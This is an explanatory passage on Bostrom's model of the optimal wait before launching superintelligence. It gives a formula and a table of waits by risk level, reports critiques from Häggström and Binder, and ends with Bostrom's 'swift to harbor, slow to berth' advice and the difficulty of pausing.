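The bottom row does not rule out waiting. Bostrom's next model lets safety research lower the risk before launch, while people go on dying of other causes. If p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best wait is

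(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or no wait at all if that is negative. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Risk removed each year | Wait if risk is 5% | Wait if risk is 20% | Wait if risk is 50% | Wait if risk is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
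| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when research is very fast, because the work is soon finished, and often when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is also sensitive to how much people care about the distant future. If people value each later year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait for a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year rises from zero to 29 years.

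The most important assumption, which Bostrom states openly, is that only people alive today count. He leaves future generations for later work. In 2003 he showed that when future generations count too, even a very long delay can be right if it makes extinction less likely. The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the advice even from the point of view of someone alive now. In *full speed ahead*, he calls speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and says that, at 58, he fears being killed by AI before he reaches 65.

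*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) considers humanity's survival instead of individual lifespans. It recommends waiting as long as another year of safety work would improve the odds by more than the chance of some other catastrophe during that year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational under this rule. Selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so giving them better safety methods may lead them to launch sooner instead of more safely.

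Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that pausing too early could look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help, and that an exemption for national security could shift the work to the military. He would base the length of the pause on test results, so a system that kept failing would wait longer for full deployment.

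This advice works only if someone can stop at that point. The simplest way is for the leading company to pause for as long as its lead lasts, but Bostrom notes that such leads are only months long. If AI systems were already building their own successors by then, the most useful period for study might pass before companies agreed to wait. Moving quickly to AGI is therefore reasonable only if the means of stopping there are in place beforehand.
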